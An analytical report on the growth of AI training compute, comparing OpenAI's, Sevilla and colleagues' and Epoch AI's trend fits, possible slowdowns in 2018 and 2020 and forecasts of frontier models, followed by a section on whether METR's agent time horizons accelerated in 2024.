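The fast trend ended around the time OpenAI published it. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) added estimates for recent large experiments to OpenAI's chart. Compute for the largest run doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. Sevilla and colleagues report the comparison behind this finding. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017, which is 0.6 of a doubling in 31 months.

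Lyzhov estimated that staying on OpenAI's trend line in 2021 would have required a training run about 100 times larger than GPT-3's, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

AlphaGo Zero contributes to both the fast trend and the stall. It comes near the end of OpenAI's series, where a high point makes a fitted line steeper, and it is the earlier record to which Lyzhov compares GPT-3. If it was an unusual project, this one outlier made growth look too fast before 2018 and too slow afterwards.

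### Three eras from 123 systems

Sevilla and colleagues collected far more data, with compute estimates for 123 "milestone" systems published between 1952 and 2022. A milestone system had to learn from data, report experimental results, advance the state of the art and be notable, for example for having more than 1,000 citations or historical importance. The researchers chose systems from 2020 onwards subjectively, because these had had little time to gather citations. They then removed five systems that had used very little compute for their time.

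"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" (2022) fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute in each era. To get confidence intervals, it resampled the systems 1,000 times and each time multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between a half and two, to allow for errors in the estimates.

| Era | Models | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 | 17.0 to 29.3 |
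| 2010 to 2022, regular-scale models | 72 | 5.7 | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| September 2015 to 2022, large-scale models | 16 | 9.9 | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The last two rows overlap in time. Sevilla and colleagues argue that in late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo, a few large companies started to train models with 10 to 100 times the compute of other models of the time. They call these models large-scale and all others regular-scale. In their account, the growth rate of compute changed around 2010, whereas in 2015 the large-scale models jumped to a higher level and the rest continued on the existing trend.

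### How they dated the eras

Many histories date the start of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, to AlexNet in 2012. Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 because most of AlexNet's features had appeared earlier. Neural networks of its size had existed since the early 2000s, and networks of similar depth since 2010. Researchers had trained networks on GPUs by 2006. Networks had beaten older methods on handwriting and language tasks by 2010, and speech researchers were moving to deep learning between 2009 and early 2012.

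Because this evidence comes from outside the compute series, it avoids the worst form of the problem Hansen illustrated with the oil shock. The date is still not fully independent of the data, since the researchers already knew OpenAI's chart. They also saw no discontinuity at the transition, so they could not determine the year from the chart.

Whether the fast era starts in 2010 or 2012 hardly affects the slopes. For all models, the doubling time is 5.6 months from 2010 (interval 5.0 to 6.2) and 5.7 months from 2012 (4.9 to 6.7). The slow era has a doubling time of 21.3 months if it ends in 2009 and 19.6 months if it ends in 2011.

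Sevilla and colleagues report no Chow test or Bai-Perron search. They fitted each era separately and compared the slopes. Their bootstrap kept the era boundaries fixed, so the intervals leave out uncertainty about the dates, but they still allow a rough check. Compute doubled 0.56 times a year from 1952 to 2009 and 2.14 times a year from 2010 to 2022, and the difference is about ten times its standard error. A correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring errors would make that standard error three times too small, but the difference would still be 3.5 corrected standard errors. This is strong evidence that the pace changed around 2010, even without a formal test.

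Later data also fit the faster era's trend. Epoch AI refitted the series in 2024 with more than three times as many estimates and found that compute for notable models had grown 4.1x a year since 2010, doubling every 5.9 months.

The evidence for the 2015 boundary is much weaker. Sevilla and colleagues first picked the large-scale models by eye, and then looked for a rule that would reproduce their choice. The rule uses a Z-score:

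$$Z = \frac{\log C - \mu}{s}$$

Here *C* is a model's training compute, and μ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of log compute among models published around the same time. Models from late 2015 onwards count as large-scale if their Z is 0.76 or more.

If the models were normally distributed around a single trend, about 22% would exceed the threshold of 0.76. In one of the paper's tables, 20 of the 83 models from 2016 to 2022 (24%) exceed it. The rule therefore picks out about as many models as it would if there were no separate group.

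Sevilla and colleagues name 13 systems that could reasonably fall on either side of the line, including Megatron-LM, OpenAI Five and DALL-E. They tested two lower thresholds on the models from 2016 to 2022:

| Threshold | Large-scale models | Their doubling time (months) | Regular-scale models | Their doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 (7.6 to 21.9) | 63 | 6.0 (4.6 to 8.5) |
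| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 (7.8 to 19.5) | 57 | 6.0 (4.6 to 8.6) |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 (8.3 to 22.1) | 51 | 6.7 (4.9 to 9.9) |

They conclude that the differences are small, which is right for the slopes. But every row assumes that there are two groups, so the exercise shows only that their growth rates, if the groups exist, don't depend much on where the analyst divides them. At the lowest threshold, 39% of the models count as large-scale, compared with 29% in a bell curve. There may be a slight excess of large models, but with 83 models this could be chance.

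### One trend that slowed, or two in parallel

Sevilla and colleagues wanted to know why their doubling time was so much longer than OpenAI's, so they refitted their data over the period OpenAI had studied. They had 31 systems between AlexNet and AlphaZero, twice as many as OpenAI had used, and found a doubling time of 3.7 months. The two datasets therefore give similar doubling times for that period. The table compares those years with the ones that followed, in months per doubling.

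| Models | September 2012 to December 2017 | December 2017 to February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 (2.8 to 6.2) | 4.5 (3.3 to 7.1) |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 (3.2 to 7.8) | 4.2 (3.1 to 6.0) |
| Large-scale | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.5), from September 2015 | 8.7 (5.4 to 14.6) |

Sevilla and colleagues offer two readings. In the single-trend reading, compute doubled about every four months until the end of 2017 and about every five months afterwards. In the two-trend reading, large-scale models began a separate trend in late 2015, while the compute of regular-scale models kept growing at the same pace throughout. If so, OpenAI found such fast growth because it fitted one line to both groups.

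The single-trend slowdown from a doubling time of 3.7 months to 4.5 is less than one standard error, so it could easily be noise. Over the whole period from 2012 to 2022, the training compute of all models together doubled every 5.7 months, which is slower than in either the early or the later years. This can happen only if the level falls between the two periods. The fitted line for the early years ends at about 10²¹ FLOP and the line for the later years starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, a twentyfold drop in December 2017.

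No event in the field matches such a drop. It most likely appears because the cut comes just after a cluster of very large game-playing systems, which raise the end of the early trend line. Much of the 3.4-month trend may therefore be due to where OpenAI's data happened to stop.

Sevilla and colleagues favoured the two-trend reading because they thought it better predicted developments after 2017, whereas Lyzhov had shown that OpenAI's single trend did not continue past that year. They also thought that a sharp rise in funding explained the large-scale models, and cited rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for the StarCraft program AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020.

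Neither reason is strong. Sevilla and colleagues had the post-2017 data when they picked the large-scale group, so a good fit to those years is not a successful prediction. Lyzhov's evidence counts against a single trend of 3.4 months but not against a single trend of 5.6 months, which fits all the models from 2010 to 2022 fairly well. The cost estimates fall from each project to the next, which looks more like one exceptional effort around AlphaGo than a lasting move to larger budgets. Sevilla and colleagues raised the possibility that AlphaGo was unique, and said they were not confident in the distinction between the two groups.

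It is also unclear whether the training compute of large-scale models grew more slowly than that of the rest. In the paper's fits from 2016 to 2022, it doubled every 10.7 months for large-scale models and every 5.9 months for regular-scale ones. The gap is about 2.2 standard errors, but this doesn't account for the researchers having chosen the groups by looking at the chart. The paper suggests several possible causes of the slower growth, including the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of building large computing clusters, and limited budgets. It also notes that companies may not have published their largest models, in which case the slowdown would be a measurement break, and that the slowdown might be noise.

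### The record-setters, with and without AlphaGo

Sevilla and colleagues also ran a fit on just the record-setting models, those that used more compute than any earlier model. They advise against relying on such fits because outliers tend to dominate them, as happened in their own results.

Record-setters doubled every 19.9 months up to 2009 and every 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016, which supports the break around 2010. The years from 2016 to 2022 depend on two systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. With them included, the paper's table gives a doubling time of 8.5 months with an interval of 2.3 to 19.3, although the text describes it as about a year. Without them it is 7.5 months, nearly the same as before 2016. (The interval printed for this last fit, 6.1 to 7.1 months, must contain an error because it excludes the estimate.)

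Removing the two AlphaGo systems raises the number of record-setters after 2016 from seven to nine, because four later models then count as records. The line also fits better, accounting for 93% of the variance instead of 66%.

There are independent reasons to treat these systems separately. The paper finds no consistent trend among game-playing systems, and its interval for their doubling time is so wide that it includes shrinking compute, while compute for vision and language models doubled steadily every 6.0 and 4.8 months. Epoch AI later excluded both AlphaGo systems from its preferred frontier fit, reasoning that most of their compute went into simulating games. It did find a slowdown around 2018, examined in the next section, when it used its top-ten definition of the frontier, which is less sensitive to outliers than the Z threshold.

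### What became of the 3.4-month forecast

The best-known use of OpenAI's trend came after the trend had stopped holding. In *AI and Compute*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Lohn and Musser (2022) extended the 3.4-month doubling trend to show that it could not last. If the price of compute stayed constant, the cost of the largest model would exceed the GDP of the United States in June 2026. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, this would happen in May 2027. By December 2025, a single model would need every GPU in every data centre for three years, and having ten times as many GPUs as estimated would delay this by only one year.

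These changes barely move the dates, because at 3.4 months per doubling a factor of ten takes only 11 months. But the line contains 15.6 doublings between the report's publication in January 2022 and June 2026. At the 5.7 months per doubling that Sevilla and colleagues estimated, those doublings would take until mid-2029, even if the starting cost and the price of compute stayed the same.

Lohn and Musser knew that GPT-3 lay below the 3.4-month trend line and wrote that the slowdown might already have begun. Their argument that this trend was unsustainable was sound, but it had little bearing on slower exponential growth. They concluded that future progress would probably depend much more on efficiency than on large increases in compute. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 1,700 times as much as GPT-3's.

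The forecasts can be scored against Epoch AI's estimates. The table starts from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020 and projects compute forward at three growth rates. Two of them, 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models, are Epoch AI's fits to data from 2010 to June 2020, so a forecaster could have calculated similar rates at the time.

| Growth after GPT-3 | GPT-4, March 2023 (FLOP) | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 (FLOP) | Grok 4, July 2025 (FLOP) |
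|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.4 months | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| 6.9x a year | 7 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 3.2x a year | 8 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| Epoch AI's estimate of actual compute | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Projecting forward from GPT-3 with a 3.4-month doubling time gives 14 times the training compute of GPT-4, 33 times that of Gemini Ultra and more than 160 times that of Grok 4. The errors would be larger if the projection started from OpenAI's trend line, which by Lyzhov's estimate was already 100 times higher in 2021. All three models fall between the lowest and highest projections from the full-decade rates, although by 2025 those projections differ by a factor of about 50.

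OpenAI's doubling time described 2012 to 2017 fairly well, but a period that short is a poor guide to later growth. For the same years, Sevilla and colleagues' larger sample gives an interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months, which includes the 5.7 months they found for the decade from 2012. Over three years, compute would grow about 7,400-fold at the short end of that interval and 56-fold at the long end. OpenAI's post gave only a central estimate.

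The stall that Lyzhov described was also a poor guide. Sevilla and colleagues' summary of Lyzhov's findings implies a doubling time of at least two years. If the compute used in the largest training run had kept doubling every two years, GPT-4 would have used about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, but Epoch AI's estimate is 25 times higher. A forecast based on the roughly three years after AlphaGo Zero would have been too low for GPT-4, by a larger factor than a forecast based on the five years before AlphaGo Zero would have been too high.

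## The slowdowns of 2018 and 2020 in frontier training compute

In 2024 Epoch AI analyzed training compute again, this time making the formal comparisons that the 2018 and 2022 studies had left out. It found no convincing break across all notable models, but it found a slowdown around 2018 among the ten largest models of the time and one around mid-2020 among the ten largest language models.

### Four candidate curves

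The researchers fitted four curves to the logarithm of compute: a straight line, a kink, a jump with a new slope after it, and a hyperbola, which represents smoothly accelerating growth. For the kink and the jump, they searched for the date with the lowest BIC. They excluded any date that left fewer than ten models on either side, so that a few unusual releases could not count as a separate era. The minimum in *TasteVal* was three.

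They also used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the models into ten groups, fits each curve to nine of them and measures the squared error on the tenth, repeating this for each group. In the usual version, the omitted models come from all parts of the period, so the fit includes models from before and after them. A low error therefore means the curve describes the series well, but is weaker evidence that it would predict the next model's compute. Finally, they drew 1,000 bootstrap samples from the list of models, refitted every curve to each sample, and counted how often each curve had a lower BIC than the straight line.

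### All notable models

Among the fits to all notable models, the straight line has the lowest BIC, at 1351.9, compared with 1354.5 for the hyperbola, 1358.1 for the kink and 1361.3 for the jump. The cross-validation errors of the four fits are almost identical, between 3.24 and 3.28. The straight line implies growth of 4.1x a year, with a 90% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x.

Forcing a kink into the trend gives growth of 5.6x a year after December 2018. But the bootstrap interval for that date runs from November 2013 to October 2023, and the interval for the growth rate runs from 3.9x to more than 100,000x. The upper limit is probably so high because a bootstrap sample contains some models several times, so a segment of ten entries near the end may hold only a few different models. This repetition also makes breaks look better than they are, so it means little that the kinked trend did better than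 a straight line in 42% of the samples.

Epoch AI also ran a chi-squared test, which gave p-values of 0.011 for the kink and 0.008 for the jump. These low values aren't reliable evidence of a break. The test compares the improvement in fit with what a few useless parameters would add by chance, but it treats the break date as an ordinary parameter, which ignores the search over hundreds of dates. Also, if the trend never changed, there is no true break date to estimate, so the theory behind the test doesn't apply.

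The published BICs and probabilities agree if Epoch AI counted four extra parameters for a jump, which puts the improvement in fit at about 13.8 on the chi-squared scale. The 5% threshold is 9.5 for four ordinary parameters, but Andrews's threshold is 12.8 for a search over the middle 90% of a long series, and this search covered about 94% of the models. The chance of such an improvement without a break is therefore closer to 5% than to 0.8%, and correlated errors would raise it further.

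### The ten largest models

The evidence for a break is much stronger among frontier models, those in the top ten by compute when they were released. The table gives the three main fits both without and with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the game-playing systems that distorted the earlier studies. BICs can be compared only within each half of the table.

| AlphaGo systems | Curve | BIC | Cross-validation error | Break date | Growth per year (after any break) |
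|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | Straight line | 222.4 | 0.53 | none | 5.3x |
| Excluded | Kink | 201.5 | 0.51 | January 2018 | 4.2x |
| Excluded | Jump | 203.2 | 0.54 | August 2018 | 4.8x |
| Included | Straight line | 239.3 | 0.74 | none | 5.3x |
| Included | Kink | 201.4 | 0.63 | January 2018 | 3.3x |
| Included | Jump | 195.1 | 0.60 | June 2018 | 4.4x |

With the AlphaGo systems excluded, the kinked trend has a BIC 21 points below the straight line's, and its BIC is lower in 100% of the bootstrap samples. Epoch AI prefers this fit, in which compute grows 4.2x a year (3.6x to 4.9x) after the break. The interval for the date of the break runs from October 2016 to August 2019, and the article labels it 80% in one place and 90% in another.

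The 100% figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because every sample is drawn from the same models and so repeats any chance bend in their trend. In cross-validation, the kink has only a small advantage (0.51 against 0.53) and the jump has none.

The kinked fit and the fit with a jump also imply different forecasts. In the kinked fit, growth slowed to 4.2x a year in 2018 and stayed slower. In the fit with a jump, the level of compute shifted in August 2018 and compute then grew 4.8x a year, with an interval of 3.8x to 6.0x that includes the unbroken line's 5.3x. Over five years, compute would grow about 1,300-fold at the kinked fit's rate and about 2,600-fold at the other. The BICs of the two fits differ by 1.7 points, too little to choose between them.

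These scores also do not establish that anything sudden happened in 2018. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) proves that, in a long enough series, the standard test for breaks will almost certainly reject a straight line when the true trend is a smooth curve that bends upwards, with no break. The same should be true of a curve that bends downwards. The only smooth curve Epoch AI tried was the hyperbola, which can represent accelerating growth but not a slowdown, so its poor BIC (261.6) was almost inevitable. A gradual slowdown over several years remains a plausible alternative, and the date interval of nearly three years is compatible with it.

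Nobody appears to have published a Chow or Bai-Perron test of training compute. The closest is the Chow scan in *TasteVal*, but its "compute multiplier" measures AI systems' research judgment, not the compute used to train them. The scan found a break in December 2025, with the doubling time falling from 14.0 months to 3.0. The interval for the new doubling time was 1.7 to 5.0 months, or 2.3 to 4.8 with the break date held fixed, so uncertainty about the date accounted for about a quarter of the full interval's width.

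### How two systems change the recent rate

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017, lie far above the other models just before the kink in January 2018, so they raise the point where the two fitted lines meet. The second line then starts higher but still ends among the models of 2023 and 2024, which makes it flatter. Including the two systems lowers the estimated recent growth rate from 4.2x to 3.3x a year. Over five years, compute would grow 1,300-fold at the higher rate and 410-fold at the lower one.

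If the lines don't have to join, this pull doesn't affect the second segment, so including the AlphaGo systems lowers the recent rate by less, from 4.8x to 4.4x. Some drop probably remains because they take two of the ten places and exclude smaller models. Epoch AI describes the 3.3x slowdown as the best fit when the AlphaGo systems are included, but in its own table the model with a jump has a BIC 6 points lower, which indicates a better fit.

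A later Epoch AI table of 428 notable models changes the estimates for these systems without explanation, giving AlphaGo Zero 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and AlphaGo Master 3.4 × 10²⁰. Sevilla and colleagues' comparison with GPT-3 implied about 2 × 10²³ for AlphaGo Zero, some 300 times as much. The new values might leave out the simulated games, which used most of the compute. Under the new values, AlphaGo Zero ranks fifth among the models published up to that time and AlphaGo Master tenth. The largest is Google's translation system GNMT, from September 2016, at 6.6 × 10²¹.

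Growth in the compute of the largest training run still slows in the revised table. Record training compute grew about 9x a year from mid-2012 to GNMT, 2.9x a year from GNMT to GPT-3 in May 2020, and 4.2x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4 in July 2025. These rates are based on a few models and on end points chosen with hindsight, but the slowdown does not depend on AlphaGo. Growth also seems to have been slowest between 2016 and 2020 and then to have partly recovered, a pattern that a trend line with a single kink cannot represent.

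Lohn (2023) had already found a slowdown after about 2017 in the same database, where a trend with a kink had a BIC 32 points lower than a straight line. Lohn counted models that came within 10% of the previous record, a rule that Epoch AI considers more sensitive to outliers than its own. Because the two analyses use the same data, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate datasets would be.

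Epoch AI also varied the size of the frontier group from the top five to the top 20. Growth along the unbroken line stayed between 5.15x and 5.44x a year, and the model with a jump beat the unbroken line in every bootstrap sample. But the BIC gap for the top ten in this test is 39.6, which is close to the 44.2 found with the AlphaGo systems included and about twice the 19.2 found without them. The test therefore seems to include the AlphaGo systems, in which case it shows the effect of changing the cutoff but not of removing the outliers.

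### Why growth might have slowed

Epoch AI suggests that from 2010 to 2018 there was a "compute overhang", meaning that researchers ran smaller experiments than the available hardware allowed. Once they saw that larger models worked better, they could scale up quickly on small clusters of chips. Beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, so growth slowed. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation.

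The revised table offers some support for this explanation. GNMT reached two thirds of 10²² FLOP in 2016, but no model in the table passed that level until Nvidia's Megatron models in September 2019. A three-year wait just below the proposed barrier is what the explanation predicts, although it could also be a coincidence or result from missing estimates.

A separate Epoch AI analysis splits the growth in training compute since 2018 into three factors. The number of chips per training run rose 1.7x a year, training time 1.5x, and the speed of each chip 1.4x. Larger clusters contributed the most, as the overhang account would suggest, but without the same breakdown for earlier years, it is unclear whether the mix changed in 2018. The results were much the same with a starting year of 2017, 2018 or 2019, so the estimated pace after the slowdown doesn't depend much on its exact date.

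### Language models catch up in 2020

Training compute grew much faster for notable language models than for the rest of the field. It rose 9.5x a year, with an interval of 7.4x to 12.2x, from June 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer (the design behind most language models since), to May 2024. The straight line again has the lowest BIC, 682.7 against 693.2 for the line with a kink.

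Among the ten largest language models, however, the kink scored 136.3 and the straight line 151.2. The kink fit better in 98% of the bootstrap samples, and it reduced the cross-validation error from 0.51 to 0.42, a much larger improvement than for the 2018 slowdown. The best-fitting date for the kink is June 2020, with an interval of April 2019 to December 2021. Training compute grew 5.0x a year afterwards (3.1x to 7.3x).

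A model with a jump fits equally well, with a BIC of 135.7, and gives compute growth of 6.7x a year after the same date. Epoch AI uses the 5x figure but accepts that the evidence is consistent with growth of up to 7x a year.

The 2020 slowdown has a more convincing explanation than the one in 2018. Language models started with far less training compute than the largest systems of other kinds. OpenAI's GPT-1 used 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in June 2018, and GPT-3 used about 17,000 times as much two years later. GPT-3 was then the largest model of any kind in the table, so language models had caught up and could only grow as fast as the frontier. Growth did slow for language models in 2020, but that is no evidence that the overall frontier slowed again that year. A forecaster who ignored the break in 2024 and projected growth of 9.5x a year for three years would have expected an 860-fold increase, compared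 with 125-fold at 5x a year.

Individual companies' series are noisier. Training compute for OpenAI's flagship GPT models grew 10.9x a year, but with only five models the interval is 4.0x to 62.6x. For Google DeepMind's largest models, the jump has a BIC 34 points lower than the straight line's and was preferred in every bootstrap sample, but its cross-validation error was higher (1.50 against 1.37). Epoch AI therefore kept the straight line, which gives growth of 4.9x a year. By the same rule, the 2018 jump without the AlphaGo systems would also be rejected, and the kink would be narrowly accepted.

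### Forecasting the largest models

Epoch AI's growth rates from before June 2020 are 3.2x a year for notable models (interval 2.7x to 3.8x) and 6.9x a year for frontier models (5.9x to 8.0x). Projected forward from GPT-3, the notable-model rate was too low for GPT-4 and the frontier rate was too high. The frontier rate comes from an unbroken line through the frontier series, so ignoring the slowdown would have made the forecast too high.

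The rates of 4x and 5x a year that Epoch AI recommended in 2024 come much closer. They give about 1.5 × 10²⁵ and 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which is estimated at 2 × 10²⁵, and 4 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵ for Gemini Ultra, which is estimated at 5 × 10²⁵. But the data behind those rates already included both models, so this is mostly a consistency check.

Grok 4, released in July 2025, is a fairer test because the data used for the fits ended in May 2024. Starting again from GPT-3, the unbroken 5.3x line gives 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP for July 2025. Epoch AI's preferred fit, the kink without the AlphaGo systems, gives 4.6 × 10²⁶, and the kink with them gives 1.5 × 10²⁶. Grok 4's training compute is estimated at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the preferred fit was within 10%. The unbroken line was too high by a factor of about three, and the kink with the AlphaGo systems was too low by about the same factor. Luck may explain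 part of this, since Grok 4 is only one model, and the jump without the AlphaGo systems, at 9.7 × 10²⁶, was off by only a factor of two.

### The trend in late 2026

In November 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that the training compute of frontier language models had grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. For all notable models since 2010, it estimates 4.7x a year (4.3x to 5.2x), slightly faster than the 2024 estimate of 4.1x. Each figure is a single rate fitted to a whole period, so a recent change might not show up in it.

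Slower growth in chip sales gives some reason to expect a slowdown in training compute. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, after growing about 6x in 2023. An earlier estimate, summarised in *global ai compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), was 3.3x a year since 2022, but it covered total capacity and included the 2023 surge. If training compute kept growing 5x a year while chip sales grew 2.5x, the share of new chips needed for the largest training run would roughly double each year.

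Developers can sustain this for a while. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year. If training runs also kept getting 1.5x longer each year, the compute used by a run that filled the largest site would grow about 5x a year. But runs cannot keep lengthening at that rate for many years, because developers eventually have to release the model.

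There are also signs that chip sales have slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI says the signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, whose sales had not yet appeared in the company's accounts for the quarter ending in July. Quarterly figures can also rise sharply, as when the total computing power of the TPUs (Google's own AI chips) that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

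A break in training compute itself would be harder to find, because developers no longer publish the figures. Epoch AI's table ends in September 2025 and has no estimate for GPT-5, Claude 4 or Gemini 2. The last large Google language model in it is Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024. The only models in it above 10²⁶ FLOP are GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which led Epoch AI's capability index in September 2026, are too recent to appear. If Google or Anthropic had doubled or halved their pace of scaling since early 2025, the change would barely show in this series.

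Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. That spending also covers running models for customers, so it cannot show whether growth in training compute has slowed.

Many of the existing estimates are rough. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's methods guide, gives 90% ranges of 3x in either direction for confident estimates, 10x for likely ones and 31x for speculative ones. GPT-4's estimate is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about hardware and training time. Forecasts for GPT-4 based on growth of 4x and 5x a year differ by a factor of only about two, so its estimate is too uncertain to show which forecast is better.

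For some models, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores, using the relationship between scores and compute in models whose compute it knows. This could create a false break in the trend if developers found a way to get more ability from the same compute, because Epoch AI would overestimate the new models' compute and better algorithms would look like faster compute growth. Epoch AI limits this problem by comparing models with others of similar efficiency. It also records fine-tuning compute separately, so if companies moved effort from the main training run to later stages, the series could show a slowdown even though total compute kept growing at the same pace.

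Even with complete data, an analyst would need years to detect a change in growth. The cross-validation error of 0.53 corresponds to about 0.73 orders of magnitude, so top-ten models typically lie a factor of about five above or below their fitted line. If growth fell from 5x to 2.5x a year and seven new models entered the top ten each year, an analyst would need about three and a half years of models after the change to distinguish the two rates at the 5% level. This estimate is based on the standard error of the slope and assumes independent errors and a known break date. If training compute had slowed along with chip sales at the start of 2024, the slowdown would become detectable in mid-2027.

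## Whether the doubling of AI task length sped up in 2024

Growth in training compute slowed after 2018, but growth in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete seems to have sped up. METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, but about every three months when the trend is fitted only to models released since the start of 2024. Most of this speed-up is probably real. Its size is less certain, because METR changed its tasks and its curve fitting, and estimates of when the speed-up began differ by half a year or more.

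### From pass rates to a seven-month doubling

The seven-month figure comes from the first version of METR's time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first scored each attempt at a task as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a continuous score, they set the pass mark at human level. For example, an attempt at one of the eight-hour machine-learning tasks in the RE-Bench suite passed if it matched the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. For most other tasks, they set the task's length to the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it. Many tasks belong to families, such as crosswords of different sizes, and the researchers gave less weight to each task in a large family.

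They then fitted the logistic curve described earlier, which gives each model a 50% horizon *h* and a steepness *β*. The horizon at any other success rate *p* follows from these two numbers:

$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so *β* must be close to 1. When *β* is 1, the odds of success are the 50% horizon divided by the length of the task. The curve therefore gives the model odds of about 1 to 2 on a two-hour task (33%) and 1 to 8 on an eight-hour task (11%).

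The researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons against release dates and found that the horizon doubled every 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249. They computed the interval by resampling task families, tasks and attempts 10,000 times, so it accounts for chance in the choice of tasks but not for a possible change in the trend partway through.

METR's early work covered nine models from 2023 and 2024 and no tasks shorter than about a minute. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet added, the time horizon doubled about every six months, but the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of about three months. The researchers decided that no forecast from such data would be robust, so they wrote 66 tasks lasting 1 to 30 seconds, which let them measure models back to GPT-2. The trend since 2019 then had a doubling time of 212 days, close to the 191 days they got from the 2023–2025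 models without the short tasks.

This check is reassuring, but the early and late parts of the line still rely on different tasks. Models from before 2023 failed everything longer than a minute, so their horizons come entirely from the short tasks. METR staff timed these, excluding the time needed to absorb the context, while contractors timed most of the longer tasks. A twofold error between the two kinds of timing would add or remove one of the roughly seven doublings between GPT-2 and GPT-4. That would change the early doubling time by about a month, too little to create a speed-up from seven months to three.

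### Six models on a faster line

Kwa and colleagues wrote that the trend in 2024 and early 2025 might be faster, since o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lay above the long-run trend line, but that the gap was difficult to distinguish from noise. The gap remained when they used continuous scores instead of pass or fail. Fitting only the 2024 models gave a doubling time of 104 days. The 2024–2025 period contained only six models, and Kwa and colleagues expressed much lower confidence in that trend than in the long-run one.

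A second set of tasks, the real software fixes in SWE-bench Verified, seemed to support the faster pace, with the horizon doubling about every 70 days. But the researchers attributed part of this to the benchmark's time estimates. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the announcement that accompanied the paper, explains that those estimates leave out the time a person needs to get to know the code, which is a larger share of a short task than of a long one. This made short tasks look shorter than they were. Weaker models could do only those tasks, so their horizons came out too low and the trend too steep.

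The paper used both trends to forecast when AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, that takes 7.4 doublings, which would end in mid-2029 at 212 days each or in April 2027 at 104 days each. The paper's own calculation allowed for several sources of noise and gave a central estimate of late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. Under the 2024–2025 trend, half the probability fell in 2027 and early 2028. METR's announcement put the difference at about two and a half years and mentioned reasons to think that recent trends predict the future better than pre-2024 trends.

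In a comment below the announcement, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued for a third option, in which each doubling takes about 10% less time than the one before. Thomas Kwa replied that the paper left this out because choosing the percentage would depend heavily on prior beliefs. He added that the 2027 and 2029–2030 dates already covered roughly the range the team thought plausible.

### Three start dates, three doubling times

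METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), a revision that enlarged the task suite, gives doubling times from three start dates. The table compares them, in days, with those from the old suite and includes 95% intervals where METR published them.

| Models included | Old suite | New suite | Yearly growth, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 (162 to 223) | 196.5 | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 (129 to 211) | 130.8 (107 to 161) | 6.9x |
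| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 17x |

METR chose the start dates and fitted one line to all the models after each date, so none of these figures is an estimate of a break. If the pace changed in October 2024, the line from January 2024 would mix nine slow months with the faster ones. If growth has been accelerating smoothly, each later start date will give a shorter doubling time, as in the table, even without a break. A later start also leaves fewer models, so chance affects the result more, and METR published no uncertainty interval for the fits from 2024.

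A forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, took the revision as confirmation of the speed-up. It called the original claim speculative because that claim was based on six data points. The later models strengthen the case, but the revision also changed the task suite used to measure the trend. Growth of 10x a year is a doubling every 110 days, which is closer to the 109 days from the old suite than to the 89 days from the new one.

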